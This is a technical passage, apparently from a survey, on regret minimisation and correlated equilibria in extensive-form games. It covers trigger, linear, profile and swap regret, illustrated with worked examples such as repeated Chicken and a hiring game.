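This regret bound holds for any player who uses the algorithm, whatever the others do. But the equilibrium guarantee needs every player's regret to be small, so a single player who learns badly leaves the record of play with a large gap. The bound also assumes that players learn what each of their sequences would have earned, including those they didn't play. Methods that use only the payoff actually received need more rounds.

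### A cheaper round for EFCCE

The same construction works for an EFCCE, with one trigger for each information set instead of one for each recommended action. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* shows that the fixed point then has a simple formula. A coarse trigger applies whatever the recommendation, so it removes the same share of weight from every action at its information set, and the learner doesn't need to compute a stationary distribution.

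At the information set where a player makes their first move, the player uses the strategy output by that information set's learner. Further down the tree, the player uses a weighted average of the strategies output by the learners on the path so far. In the building example, suppose the learner for the first choice has weight 0.6 and outputs a strategy of agreeing to 80% of requests for a discount, while the learner for the second choice has weight 0.4 and outputs a strategy of agreeing to 30%. At the second choice, the contractor then agrees with probability 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6.

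This calculation takes time proportional to the number of sequences times the depth of the player's decisions. In five rounds of Chicken, that product is about 3,400.

### Faster rates from predictable opponents

No learner can guarantee total regret below the order of √T against an opponent who chooses payoffs to hurt it. But when all players use the same kind of algorithm, their strategies change only a little from one round to the next. An optimistic learner takes advantage of this by using the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. In practice, it counts the most recent round twice when it chooses its next strategy.

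Let η be the learning rate, which controls how far a strategy can move in one round. The regret of an optimistic learner is at most on the order of

1/η + η · Σₜ (change in payoffs from round t − 1 to round t)².

If every player's strategy moves by an amount proportional to η, so do the payoffs, and the sum is of order T · η². The bound becomes 1/η + η³ · T. It is smallest when η is about T^(−1/4), which gives total regret of order T^(1/4).

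This argument works only if the fixed points move slowly, but they can move quickly even when the deviations change slowly. Suppose a process switches from bid to decline with probability 0.001 and back with probability 0.003, so its stationary distribution puts 3/4 on bid. If the two probabilities are swapped, each changes by only 0.002, but the weight on bid falls to 1/4. If neither probability changes by more than 1% of its own value, the odds of bidding change by at most about 2%. The faster method therefore uses learners whose weights change by small percentages, not just by small amounts.

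In a tree, the player computes one stationary distribution after another along each path, so errors can build up. Direct extensions of the known arguments for matrix games give a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the tree. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics* proves a bound on the instability that grows with the sum of the numbers of actions along a path instead of their product. This gives an EFCE gap of order T^(−3/4), with a factor polynomial in the size of the game.

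Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, reduced total trigger regret to the order of log T. They use a learning rate that doesn't depend on T, and a bound with a third term:

regret ≤ (constant/η) · log T + A · Σₜ (change in payoffs)² − B · Σₜ (change in own strategy)².

Payoffs change only when other players' strategies change, so if η is small enough, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones when we add the bounds for all players. Each bound applies to the larger of the regret and zero, so its left side can't be negative. The total squared movement of all strategies is therefore at most of order log T. Substituting this into the bound for a single player shows that each player's regret is also at most of that order. Earlier attempts to combine many small learners in a tree failed at this step because ordinary regret can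 be negative, and a large negative value for one learner could allow large movement elsewhere.

| Method | Total trigger regret | EFCE gap | Rounds needed to cut the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farina and colleagues | √T | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Optimistic learners with stable fixed points | T^(1/4) | T^(−3/4) | about 22 times as many |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | log T | (log T)/T | slightly more than 10 times as many |

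The table leaves out factors that depend on the game, and these can be very large. The bound by Anagnostides and colleagues is a universal constant times

n · |Σ|^3.5 · ‖Q‖ · |Z| · |A| · d · log T,

where n is the number of players, ‖Q‖ the largest possible sum of a player's sequence weights, |Z| the number of leaves, |A| the largest number of actions at an information set, and d the depth of a player's decisions. For five rounds of Chicken, the factors before log T multiply to about 5 × 10¹⁵. Even if the universal constant were 1, this bound would fall below the older one only after about 10²⁸ rounds. For trees of this size, the case for the faster methods therefore has to come from experiments.

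The faster rates also apply when the record contains the players' lotteries. If it instead contains one sampled plan per player per round, the sampling error still shrinks only like 1/√T.

### Experiments

*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics* compares three learning rules on four games: three-player versions of Kuhn poker, liar's dice and Goofspiel, and the two-player game Sheriff. The first rule, multiplicative weights, raises or lowers each probability by a factor that depends on past payoffs. The second is its optimistic version, and the third is regret matching⁺, which resets negative running totals of regret to zero. A round takes about the same amount of computation under all three.

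For EFCE, the optimistic rule did at least as well as the other two in every game, even though regret matching⁺ usually beats methods with better theoretical guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. In Sheriff, the optimistic rule's gap was about ten times smaller. But the step sizes for the two multiplicative rules were the best of five values tried, while regret matching⁺ has no step size to tune.

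The ranking of the rules changed for EFCCE. Regret matching⁺ did better than the optimistic rule in liar's dice and Goofspiel, and plain multiplicative weights did better than its optimistic version in Kuhn poker. A rule that works well for one kind of equilibrium may therefore not work well for another. Because its fixed points take less computation, the EFCCE method reached a given EFCCE gap in less running time than the EFCE method in all four games, often by a wide margin.

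Anagnostides and colleagues tested their algorithm on three-player Kuhn poker and on two-player versions of Goofspiel and Sheriff. Its trigger regret grew roughly like log T in all three games. They compared it with counterfactual regret minimisation, adapted to trigger deviations and using either regret matching or regret matching⁺. Counterfactual regret minimisation sometimes had lower regret over the rounds they ran, but its regret grew faster in Goofspiel and Sheriff. They conclude that their algorithm is preferable when the required precision is high enough.

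These runs used a learning rate of 1, but the proof requires a rate below 1/4,096, and far lower in a large tree. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm works well at a learning rate the theorem doesn't cover.

Both sets of experiments left out alternation, where the players update in turn instead of at the same time, and linear averaging, which gives later rounds more weight. These tricks speed up learning in two-player zero-sum games, but nobody had shown that the guarantee for EFCE still holds with either of them. Poker software often uses both, so anyone who adapts it should turn them off or measure the gap of the final record.

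### Three ways to misread a run

Ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation has low external regret, so in general it guarantees only that the record of play approaches an NFCCE. Suppose two players cycle through the three diagonal cells of Moulin and Vial's game. Each has one information set, and neither would have earned more by playing a fixed action, so there is no regret at either information set. But their record is the diagonal device discussed earlier, which has a gap of 2/3 as a correlated equilibrium. To claim an EFCE, one has to run an algorithm for trigger regret or apply the EFCE test to the record.

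Another mistake is to average each player's strategies separately, which loses the information about which actions were played together. Suppose two drivers in Chicken alternate between (yield, dare) and (dare, yield). Every round is a Nash equilibrium, so the distribution of their joint actions is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver earns 4.5 on average. If we average the drivers' strategies separately, each driver yields half the time, independently of the other. They then crash in a quarter of games and earn only 3.75 each on average, and either driver could gain 0.25 by always yielding.

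Programs for two-player zero-sum games usually output these averages, which is safe because in those games the averages approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the program has to store the strategies from every round, which takes about 11 gigabytes for a million rounds of the five-round game. If the device will make only one draw, the program can instead choose a round at random before the run starts and keep only the strategies from that round.

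Taking the strategies from the last round as the answer is also a mistake. Players randomise independently within a round, so if their strategies form even an NFCCE, no player can gain by switching to a fixed plan, and the strategies are a Nash equilibrium. A learning method whose last round always came close to a correlated equilibrium would therefore also find approximate Nash equilibria. If it did so to high precision in polynomial time, it would solve a PPAD-complete problem.

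The experiments by Anagnostides and colleagues fit this argument. In Goofspiel and Sheriff, the players' average trigger regret approached zero, but play did not converge to a Nash equilibrium. In three-player Kuhn poker, play converged to one after only a few rounds, but the researchers note that such convergence is not typical outside two-player zero-sum games.

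## Guarding against more deviations at polynomial cost

A player with no trigger regret can still profit by disobeying recommendations. The password device in the hiring game is an EFCE, yet an applicant who always sends the letter meant for the strong type raises their expected payoff from 3.5 to 5. No trigger deviation can do this, because trigger deviations react only to recommendations for situations the player has reached. Several larger sets of deviations cover such cases, and a learner can guard against some of these sets with computation polynomial in the size of the tree.

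### Using the device after disobeying

Under an EFCE, recommendations stop once a player disobeys. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) drops this restriction. In its behavioural deviations, a player at any information set can follow the recommendation without looking at it, choose an action without looking, or look and then choose. The choice can depend on every recommendation the player has seen so far. Such a player could profit by entering the earlier guessing game against the device's advice.

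The difficulty is the number of different memories a player might have. With two actions at each information set, the player either saw one recommendation, saw the other, or did not look at each past decision. Suppose two players take turns to stop or continue, with 30 decisions each. The tree has only about 120 nodes, but a player can arrive at the last decision with 3²⁹, or about 7 × 10¹³, different memories. Morrill and colleagues therefore define four smaller sets of deviations and extend counterfactual regret minimisation to handle them. The amount of computation needed depends on the set. In their experiments, larger sets usually led to better play, and the strongest of the four often did nearly as well as the full set in games small enough to run both.

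The original paper claimed that these smaller sets cover all trigger deviations. A corrected version (2022) withdrew the unqualified claim after a counterexample. The claim holds only under a stricter form of rationality that also applies at individual information sets, which the paper's algorithm achieves.

### Linear maps of the strategy set

The applicant's trick of copying the strong type's letter is a linear map but not a behavioural deviation, because it uses a recommendation from a branch that play never reached. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, study all deviations of the form x → Ax, where x lists a player's sequence weights and the matrix A turns every valid strategy into another valid strategy. They use the hiring game and the password device as their example. The matrix for copying is as follows.

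| New weight | Strong, eager | Strong, generic | Weak, eager | Weak, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong, eager** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Strong, generic** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weak, eager** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weak, generic** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column gives one recommended sequence's contribution to the new strategy. A plan contains exactly one of the strong type's two letters, so the new strategy is valid for every plan only if those two columns contribute equal totals at each information set. Here both contribute 1 for the strong type and 1 for the weak type. The weak type's two columns must also contribute equal totals, and the shares from the strong and weak columns must add up to 1. Farina and Pipis prove that conditions of this kind, passed down from the root, describe every linear map in any tree with perfect recall. There are on the order of |Σ|² conditions, where |Σ|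 is the number of the player's sequences.

A learner can then use the construction of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, with these matrices as the deviations. A fixed point x = Ax always exists, and the learner can find one by solving a linear program that combines this equation with the sequence-form equations. For the copying map, any strategy in which both types send the eager letter with the same probability is a fixed point. The root-down calculation for trigger deviations no longer works, because the weights in one branch can now depend on those in another. For the same reason, the proof of regret of order log T for trigger deviations does not carry over directly.

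If all players learn this way, the record of play approaches a linear correlated equilibrium (LCE). Every NFCE is an LCE and every LCE is an EFCE, and both inclusions can be strict. Guarding against more deviations can lower the players' payoffs. In the hiring game, the LCEs are exactly the NFCEs, in which the company hires nobody.

### Questions in any order

In *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (2023), Zhang, Farina and Sandholm interpret linear maps as the deviations available to a player who can ask the device what it recommends at an information set. The player can ask any number of questions at any time, including about situations that have not arisen. But each question must concern an information set that could come next if the player had followed the device's answers so far. A weak applicant can ask which letter the strong type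 should send, but can't then ask about the weak type's letter, because no play of the game includes both.

The paper proves that these deviations are exactly the linear maps. All of a player's questions lie along one path, so what the player learns corresponds to a single sequence in the device's plan. The new weight of each sequence is therefore a weighted sum of old weights. Combining answers from two separate branches would require multiplying two weights, which is not linear.

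The freedom to wait before asking can matter as much as the freedom to ask about other situations. In one of their examples, a player decides whether to enter a guessing game before learning which of two games it will be. The device's instructions at two other information sets reveal the right guesses, one for each game. A player who must ask exactly one question per decision has to ask before knowing which game will follow, while one who can wait enters first, learns which game it is, asks the relevant question and guesses correctly.

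This interpretation also leads to a faster algorithm. If a player can reach the same situation by taking actions and asking questions in different orders, the algorithm treats it as one state. There are then at most about |Σ|² combinations of the player's own sequence and the device's, or 470,000 in five rounds of Chicken. Counterfactual regret minimisation can run on these states, so computing the fixed point takes most of the time in each round. The proven bound on time per round falls from about |Σ|¹⁰ to |Σ|^2.37, ignoring logarithms, while total regret stays of order |Σ|² · √T.

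The experiments confirm a large saving.

| Game | Leaves | Time per round, Farina and Pipis | Time per round, Zhang and colleagues | Speedup in reaching the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-player Kuhn poker | 3,960 | 195 ms | 5.65 ms | 595 times |
| Ridesharing | 484 | 160 ms | 0.68 ms | 1,667 times |
| Three-player Leduc poker | 4,500 | 12.1 s | 42 ms | 10,179 times |
| Sheriff | 2,376 | 50.2 s | 114 ms | 10,800 times |

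The two largest speedups are for rough answers. At 50 seconds per round, the older method could finish only about 430 rounds of Sheriff in its six-hour limit, and its gap was still 2.06.

Farina and Pipis also tested whether guarding against trigger deviations protects against linear ones in practice. In three-player Kuhn poker with 13 card ranks, their method reduced both kinds of regret. The trigger-regret algorithm reduced only trigger regret, while its linear regret moved erratically.

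### Deviations that combine two answers

By computer search, Farina and Pipis found an LCE that is not an NFCE. In their example, one player has two information sets, A and B, with two actions at each, and no single play reaches both. The device draws five combinations of plans with equal probability. The player can gain 10.1 on average by choosing action 1 at both information sets unless the device recommends action 2 at both. Under this deviation, the new weight of action 2 at A is the product of the old weights of action 2 at A and at B, so the map is a polynomial of degree two.

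For such maps, sequence weights alone do not determine the effect of a deviation. If a player chooses each of two actions half the time at two decision points on separate branches, the lottery over plans might always match the two choices or always mismatch them. A linear map gives the same result for both lotteries, but a map of degree two may not. The learner therefore has to track a lottery over plans.

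The fixed point also becomes harder to find. In the hiring game, let s be 1 if the plan tells a strong applicant to send the eager letter and 0 otherwise, and let w be the same for a weak applicant. Consider the deviation

s′ = w, w′ = 1 − s · w.

If the applicant randomises separately for each type, s and w become probabilities. A fixed point then needs s = w and w = 1 − w², so w = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With many information sets, the fixed-point conditions become a large system of polynomial equations. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that a learner who must play independently at each information set faces a PPAD-hard problem even for degree two. The learner cannot avoid computing fixed points, because Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale had already shown that any efficient learner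 of this kind could also be used to compute them.

A learner can avoid the problem by playing a lottery over plans. Applied repeatedly, the deviation above changes the plan (s, w) = (1, 1) to (1, 0), then to (0, 1), then back to (1, 1). If the learner draws each plan with probability 1/3, the deviation only exchanges them, so the average weights remain 2/3 and 2/3. Zhang and colleagues call such a lottery an expected fixed point. It is enough for low regret because payoffs are linear in the sequence weights, so the expected payoff depends only on the average weights.

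To find an approximate one, start from any strategy x₁, apply the deviation repeatedly and mix the first L strategies with equal probability. The average change is

(1/L) · [(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_{L+1} − x_L)] = (x_{L+1} − x₁)/L,

because all the terms in between cancel. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the error is at most 2/L, so 200 steps reduce it to 0.01. When a step produces a randomised strategy, the method turns it into a lottery over plans before applying the deviation again.

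### How the cost rises with the degree

Zhang and colleagues also extend the question-and-answer interpretation by giving a deviating player k copies of the device, all with the same plan. The player can question each copy along a different path, so with two copies a player can learn the instructions for both types of applicant. A learner can guard against these deviations in N^O(k)/ε² rounds, where N is the number of leaves in the player's own decision tree. These deviations are the linear maps when k = 1 and include all deviations when k = N.

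Every polynomial map of degree k can be carried out with enough copies, though a deep tree may require many. Guarding against these maps takes N^(O(kd)³)/ε² rounds, where d is the depth of the player's decisions. For fixed k, this is polynomial in N if the player makes only a few decisions in a row, but in a long, lopsided tree the bound can be too large to be useful.

To remove the dependence on depth, a learner has to search the set of maps more directly. This raises another problem, which is to recognise whether a given map turns every valid strategy into a valid one. For polynomials of low degree this is computationally hard. The same difficulty arises for linear maps when the strategy set is a general convex set and the algorithm can only test whether a point belongs to it. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium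 in General Convex Games*, showed that a learner can manage without recognising valid maps. Given a candidate map, their procedure does one of two things:

- It finds a strategy that the map leaves unchanged, which is all the learner needs for that round, even if the map is invalid elsewhere.
- It finds an inequality that rules out the candidate but no valid map, and the learner continues the search.

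This gives polynomial-time methods for learning an LCE and for computing one centrally in general convex games, which include routing, resource allocation and extensive-form games.

*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear maps. It represents a strategy x by a list of features m(x), such as all products of up to ℓ sequence weights, and considers deviations of the form K · m(x) + c. If these deviations have k coefficients in total, the learner needs a number of rounds polynomial in k and 1/ε, whatever the depth of the tree. A centralized algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in k and log(1/ε). It uses the "ellipsoid against hope" method with a second ellipsoid search inside each step, which finds the expected fixed point much more precisely than repeatedly applying the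 deviation could.

The number of coefficients still grows quickly with the degree. For a player in five rounds of Chicken, it is as follows.

| Degree | Features | Coefficients | Storage for one deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 467,172 | 4 megabytes |
| 2 | 234,269 | 160 million | 1.3 gigabytes |
| 3 | 53.6 million | 36.6 billion | 293 gigabytes |

So degree two already takes a lot of computation in a tree with 1,024 leaves, before counting the rounds. The researchers did not try to optimise the powers in their bounds, but some growth with k is unavoidable against a hostile opponent. They prove that for every k there is a decision problem in which a learner's regret stays above ε for at least √k/4 rounds, or for a number of rounds exponential in ε^(−1/6) if that is smaller.

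### Opponents who exploit the learner

The choice of deviations matters most when a player uses a learning algorithm against an opponent who knows this and plans ahead. Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a bidder uses a standard algorithm with low external regret, the seller can change the auction over time so that the bidder makes no profit.

The Stackelberg value is a natural limit on such exploitation. It is the most the opponent could earn by committing to one strategy, pure or mixed, if the learner gave a best response and broke ties in the opponent's favour. An opponent can get close to this value against any learner with low external regret by playing that strategy every round. The learner is safe from manipulation if the opponent can't earn substantially more than this by varying their play.

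Low trigger regret does not guarantee this. In the hiring game, suppose the applicant is the learner and the company plans ahead. If the company commits to one strategy, both types have the same chance of a job, as in an NFCE, so the company's Stackelberg value is 6. But repeated play can also reproduce the password device if the company changes the password between rounds. The applicant then has no trigger regret, and the company averages 6.5.

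With no linear regret, the applicant would be safe in this game. Let H be the share of rounds in which a strong applicant would get the job, and h the share for a weak one. The company's average payoff is 6 + 2H − 3h. If a weak applicant gains nothing by copying the strong type's letter, then h ≥ H, so the company gets at most 6 − H. In 2022 Yishay Mansour and colleagues showed that for Bayesian games, in which players have private types, low linear regret is necessary for this kind of protection. The only condition they proved sufficient is a stronger one, low polytope swap regret.

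*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient in two-player games. Its profile swap regret starts from a table with one entry for each pair of a learner's sequence and an opponent's sequence. Each entry is the product of the two sequences' weights, averaged over all rounds. This table determines both players' average payoffs. It can be split into a weighted average of situations where both players use fixed strategies. Each split gives a weighted average of what the learner could gain by switching to a best response in each situation. Profile swap regret is the smallest such average over all possible splits, multiplied by the number of rounds.

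If it is zero, the record has the same payoffs as one in which the opponent used several fixed strategies and the learner best-responded to each. The opponent earns at most the Stackelberg value with each strategy, and therefore on average. Such a record also has no linear regret, since no map can improve on a best response.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose profile swap regret after T rounds is of order √T. Over those rounds, an opponent can gain at most on the order of √(dT) more than the Stackelberg value, where d is the dimension of the game. The algorithm requires the opponent's strategy from each round as input. A learner who sees only what their own strategies would have earned needs low polytope swap regret instead, and Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that no efficient algorithm for achieving this was known.

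### One method for linear and profile regret

In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues control both kinds of regret with a simpler algorithm. It compares the actual record with a hypothetical one in which the learner always plays a best response. Each round has four steps.

1. Take U, the sum of the differences between the two records so far.
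2. Solve a two-player zero-sum game in which the learner picks a strategy to keep the next entry from adding to U, and an imaginary opponent picks payoffs to make it add as much as possible.
3. Play the learner's strategy from this game. In the imaginary record, enter the imaginary opponent's payoffs together with a best response to them.
4. Observe the real payoffs, enter them in the actual record with the strategy played, and update U.

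The minimax theorem ensures that the new difference never points in the same direction as U. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of U grows only like √T, so the average difference shrinks like 1/√T. The imaginary record has neither linear nor profile swap regret, and the actual record approaches such records.

For a strategy set of dimension d, total linear regret is of order d · √T, compared with at least d⁴ · √T for the method of Daskalakis and colleagues. The researchers also prove that no learner can do better than order d · √T on every convex set. Ignoring constants, the new bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 in five-round Chicken after about 5 billion rounds of learning, compared with 2 × 10¹⁵ under the |Σ|² · √T bound for the earlier tree methods. However, the new bound requires a change of coordinates before learning starts, which may itself be slow. An extension of the algorithm covers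 the feature-based deviations.

### When the stronger guarantees are useful

In a two-player zero-sum game, low external regret secures the best payoff a player can guarantee, so guarding against larger sets of deviations adds little. Trigger regret is enough for computing an EFCE when the device controls exactly when players see their recommendations. Linear regret is safer if players might be able to ask the device about situations they are not in, for example by giving recommendation software a false description of the game so far. Profile swap regret suits a program that will play repeatedly against a person or company with the time and incentive to study it.

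Profile swap regret is less suitable for designing a device. When both players keep it low, there is a device for each player that produces the outcome and satisfies that player's own obedience constraints. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that there may be no single device that recommends whole plans, produces the outcome and satisfies both players' constraints.

Profile swap regret is also hard to audit, because computing it from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games where each player moves once. Anyone who relies on it being low therefore has to trust the proof for the algorithm and check that the program implements the algorithm correctly. For linear regret, a linear program can measure the regret directly from the record.

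## Learning when whole strategies are recommended in advance

A player who sees a whole plan before the game can react to any part of it, so learning an NFCE requires low swap regret over all plans. The deviations discussed so far, from triggers to low-degree polynomials, are all special cases of swap deviations. Blum and Mansour's method guards against every deviation, but the number of rounds it needs grows with the number of plans.

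Blum and Mansour asked whether a learner could learn in far fewer rounds. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives an algorithm that does so when the required accuracy is low. Dagan and colleagues independently found nearly the same algorithm.

### Disobeying one recommendation or all of them

Many papers on correlated equilibrium use internal regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by disobeying just one of the possible recommendations. Swap regret is at most the number of actions times internal regret, so this restriction matters little when there are few actions. When a player has billions of plans, the bound is so loose that low internal regret guarantees almost nothing about swap regret.

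Suppose both drivers in the five-round game pick a reduced plan uniformly at random. Each then yields half the time after every history, so always yielding would add 0.25 per round, and each driver's swap regret is 1.25. Because always yielding is a single fixed plan, the drivers are not even playing an NFCCE. Internal regret measures the gain from disobeying just one recommendation. The most profitable one to disobey is "always dare", which brings 17.5 when always yielding would bring 20, but it is drawn with probability 1/2³¹. Internal regret is therefore 2.5/2³¹, or about 10⁻⁹.

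Peng and Rubinstein point out that uniform play is a 1/n-approximate equilibrium of any game with n actions per player if the gap is measured by internal regret, which counts only the gain from disobeying a single recommendation. Minimising internal regret is therefore trivial in very large games, as Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) also observe in *The Hidden Game Problem*. A small reported gap for an NFCE is meaningless unless it covers the total gain from disobeying after every recommendation.

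### Learners at different speeds

The new algorithm starts from any learner whose external regret falls to ε within M rounds. It arranges copies of this learner in d levels and plays for T = Mᵈ rounds. The single copy at the top runs for all T rounds and holds each strategy for Mᵈ⁻¹ rounds. Each copy at the next level runs for Mᵈ⁻¹ rounds and holds each strategy for Mᵈ⁻² rounds. At the bottom, each copy changes its strategy every round, and a new copy replaces it after M rounds. Before a copy at any level changes strategy, it averages the payoffs since its last change and treats the average as the payoffs from a single round.

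With M = 10 and d = 3, the top level's strategy changes every 100 rounds. The middle level's changes every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and the bottom level's changes every round and restarts every 10. In each round, the player picks one of the three levels with equal probability and draws a plan from that level's current strategy.

Holding a strategy for a long time limits what a player can learn from a recommendation. Suppose each player drew one plan per round from a lottery spread over billions of plans and recorded only that plan. Nearly every plan would appear just once in a record of a few hundred rounds, so a player who received one of them could look up the round and know exactly what the other player had received. If the record instead contains the lotteries, a player who receives a plan from the top level learns at most which block of rounds it belongs to. Blum and Mansour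 had proved that a learner who must play a single action each round needs on the order of N/ε² rounds, where N is the number of actions. The new method avoids this limit only because it counts the lotteries themselves rather than single plans drawn from them.

### Why the next level pays for a swap

Number the levels from 0 at the top, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let Rᵢ be the average payoff of the strategies at level i. Let Sᵢ be the average payoff a player would have earned by using the best fixed plan for each level-i copy's lifetime. Each copy has external regret of at most ε, so Sᵢ − Rᵢ ≤ ε.

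Now consider swapping the plans that level i recommends. Each strategy there stays the same for one holding period, and no replacement can beat the best fixed plan for that period. A holding period at level i is a lifetime at level i + 1, so the swaps gain at most Sᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ. But the copies at level i + 1 themselves earn at least Sᵢ₊₁ − ε. If a swap at one level would have gained a lot, the next level down has already earned most of the difference. Payoffs cannot exceed 1, so they cannot keep rising by large amounts from level to level. Averaged over the levels, the gain is at most

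(1/d) · Σ (Sᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) = (1/d) · Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ) + (S_d − S₀)/d ≤ ε + 1/d.

The following made-up figures show the calculation for three levels with ε = 0.05.

| Level | Best fixed plan per lifetime | Level earns | Best fixed plan per holding period | Most that swaps can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Bottom | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

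The last column averages 0.183, which equals 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.50)/3. The true swap regret may be lower, because the bound allows deviations that change a plan's replacement from period to period, while a real deviation must always use the same replacement.

### Running the method in a tree

This argument does not depend on the number of plans, so any efficient external-regret learner works. Dagan and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimisation is enough for a game tree. Peng and Rubinstein instead use multiplicative weights over the plans and show how to sample from these weights in polynomial time. The recursion that counts reduced plans can also sum their weights, and the learner can then draw a plan one action at a time, starting from the root.

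To use the record as a device, we draw a round, then a level for each player separately, then a plan from each player's strategy at that level. Merging a player's d strategies into one behaviour strategy would leave the probability of every leaf unchanged, but it could change what the player can infer about the others from a recommended plan. The program therefore has to store the levels separately.

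### Rounds needed for a given accuracy

A learner with N plans needs M to be on the order of log N/ε² rounds to reach external regret ε. With 1/ε levels, the total is about (log N/ε²)^(1/ε), or (log N)^Õ(1/ε) in shorter notation. In a tree, log N is at most the number of the player's information sets times the logarithm of the largest number of actions, so for any fixed ε the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the tree. This was the first polynomial-time method for an approximate NFCE at any fixed accuracy. Researchers had long suspected that none existed, which was one reason they developed weaker concepts such as the EFCE.

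In the five-round game, log N is about 21.5. The second column below keeps only the leading term (log N)^(1/ε). The third gives the number of rounds that the proof guarantees is enough with the best choice of d and multiplicative weights, whose external regret is at most 2√(log N/M). The last two columns ignore constants.

| Gap ε | (log N)^(1/ε) | Guaranteed by the proof | Blum and Mansour | External regret only |
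|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 460 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 86 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10⁶⁶ | 5 × 10¹² | 2,100 |

At ε = 0.1, even the optimistic count exceeds Blum and Mansour's, although each round of their algorithm takes far more computation. A gap of 0.5 is half the range of payoffs, which is too large to be a close approximation to equilibrium. Uniform random play does better in five rounds of Chicken, where its gap of 1.25 is less than 4% of the payoff range of 35.

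The new method's advantage is that it scales better as the tree grows. Adding a sixth round of Chicken doubles log N, so at ε = 0.5 the new method's leading term rises from 460 to about 1,900, while Blum and Mansour's count grows by a factor of almost nine billion.

Greater accuracy requires many more rounds. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) gives the total regret of the method as order T · log log(NT)/log T. If we ignore the double logarithm, halving the gap requires doubling log T, which means squaring the number of rounds. A method with total regret of order √T needs only four times as many rounds to halve the gap.

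### An adversary with its own time scales

Both 2023 papers also proved that this slow rate is largely unavoidable in matrix games with many actions. In each round, the adversary of Dagan and colleagues gives a reward of 1 to one action and 0 to the others. It arranges the actions on a binary tree, unrelated to any game tree, and visits the leaves from left to right. In each round, it rewards a random vertex on the path from the root to the current leaf, slightly favoring deeper vertices.

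A learner who plays a vertex near the top of the path would have done better by swapping it for the vertex below, and playing off the path earns nothing. The learner can cancel the gain from this swap only by continuing to play the upper vertex after the path has moved to its other child, when the swap loses reward. To prevent this, the adversary assigns two actions to each vertex. Halfway through a vertex's time on the path, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to move the reward from one action to the other.

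With more than 4T actions, every learner has average swap regret of at least order 1/(log T)⁶ against this adversary. Peng and Rubinstein's construction gives a stronger lower bound of order 1/log T, so the number of rounds needed to reach average swap regret ε is exponential in 1/ε, as it is for the algorithm.

These results left the question open for game trees. A plan's payoff in a tree is a sum over leaves, so plans that share most of their instructions have similar payoffs. An adversary therefore cannot reward one plan out of billions and give nothing to plans that are nearly identical to it.

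### Hiding the targets in a game tree

Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this restriction by using random plans. In their tree, the learner picks one of k options, then receives one of n questions and answers yes or no. A plan consists of an option and an answer to each question, so each option has 2ⁿ plans, although the tree has only 2kn leaves.

Before play starts, the adversary draws a long list of random plans as targets. To reward a target, it gives every plan with the same option a reward equal to the share of answers that agree with the target minus the share that disagree. Plans with other options get nothing. The target gets 1, while an unrelated plan agrees on about half the answers and gets close to 0. With 10,000 questions, the chance that two random plans score above 0.1 or below −0.1 against each other is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²². Even among a billion targets, the chance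 that any pair does so is at most about 0.0002. The targets therefore behave almost like separate actions in a matrix game, and the adversary can reward them in the same order as before.

Two facts limit what the learner can gain from a plan that resembles several targets at once. First, the learner knows nothing about a target until the adversary first rewards it, so any plan it plays before then can resemble the target only by luck, however long the learner computes. Second, within each option, the adversary rewards its targets in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one. By the time the learner can deliberately imitate a later target, the adversary no longer rewards the earlier ones. Anagnostides and colleagues use these two facts to turn any learner in the tree into a learner for the matrix game with almost the same payoffs. The profitable swaps in the matrix game then carry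 over to the tree.

The construction needs k of order log T options, and the matrix bound leaves a regret ε of order 1/k⁶. Keeping N targets unrelated to within ε takes n of order log N/ε² questions, which is at most order (log N)¹³. The number of leaves, d, is therefore at most of order (log N)¹⁴. This gives the theorem's exponents. There are arbitrarily large trees in which no learner can guarantee an expected swap regret below ε within

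T ≤ exp(c · min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)})

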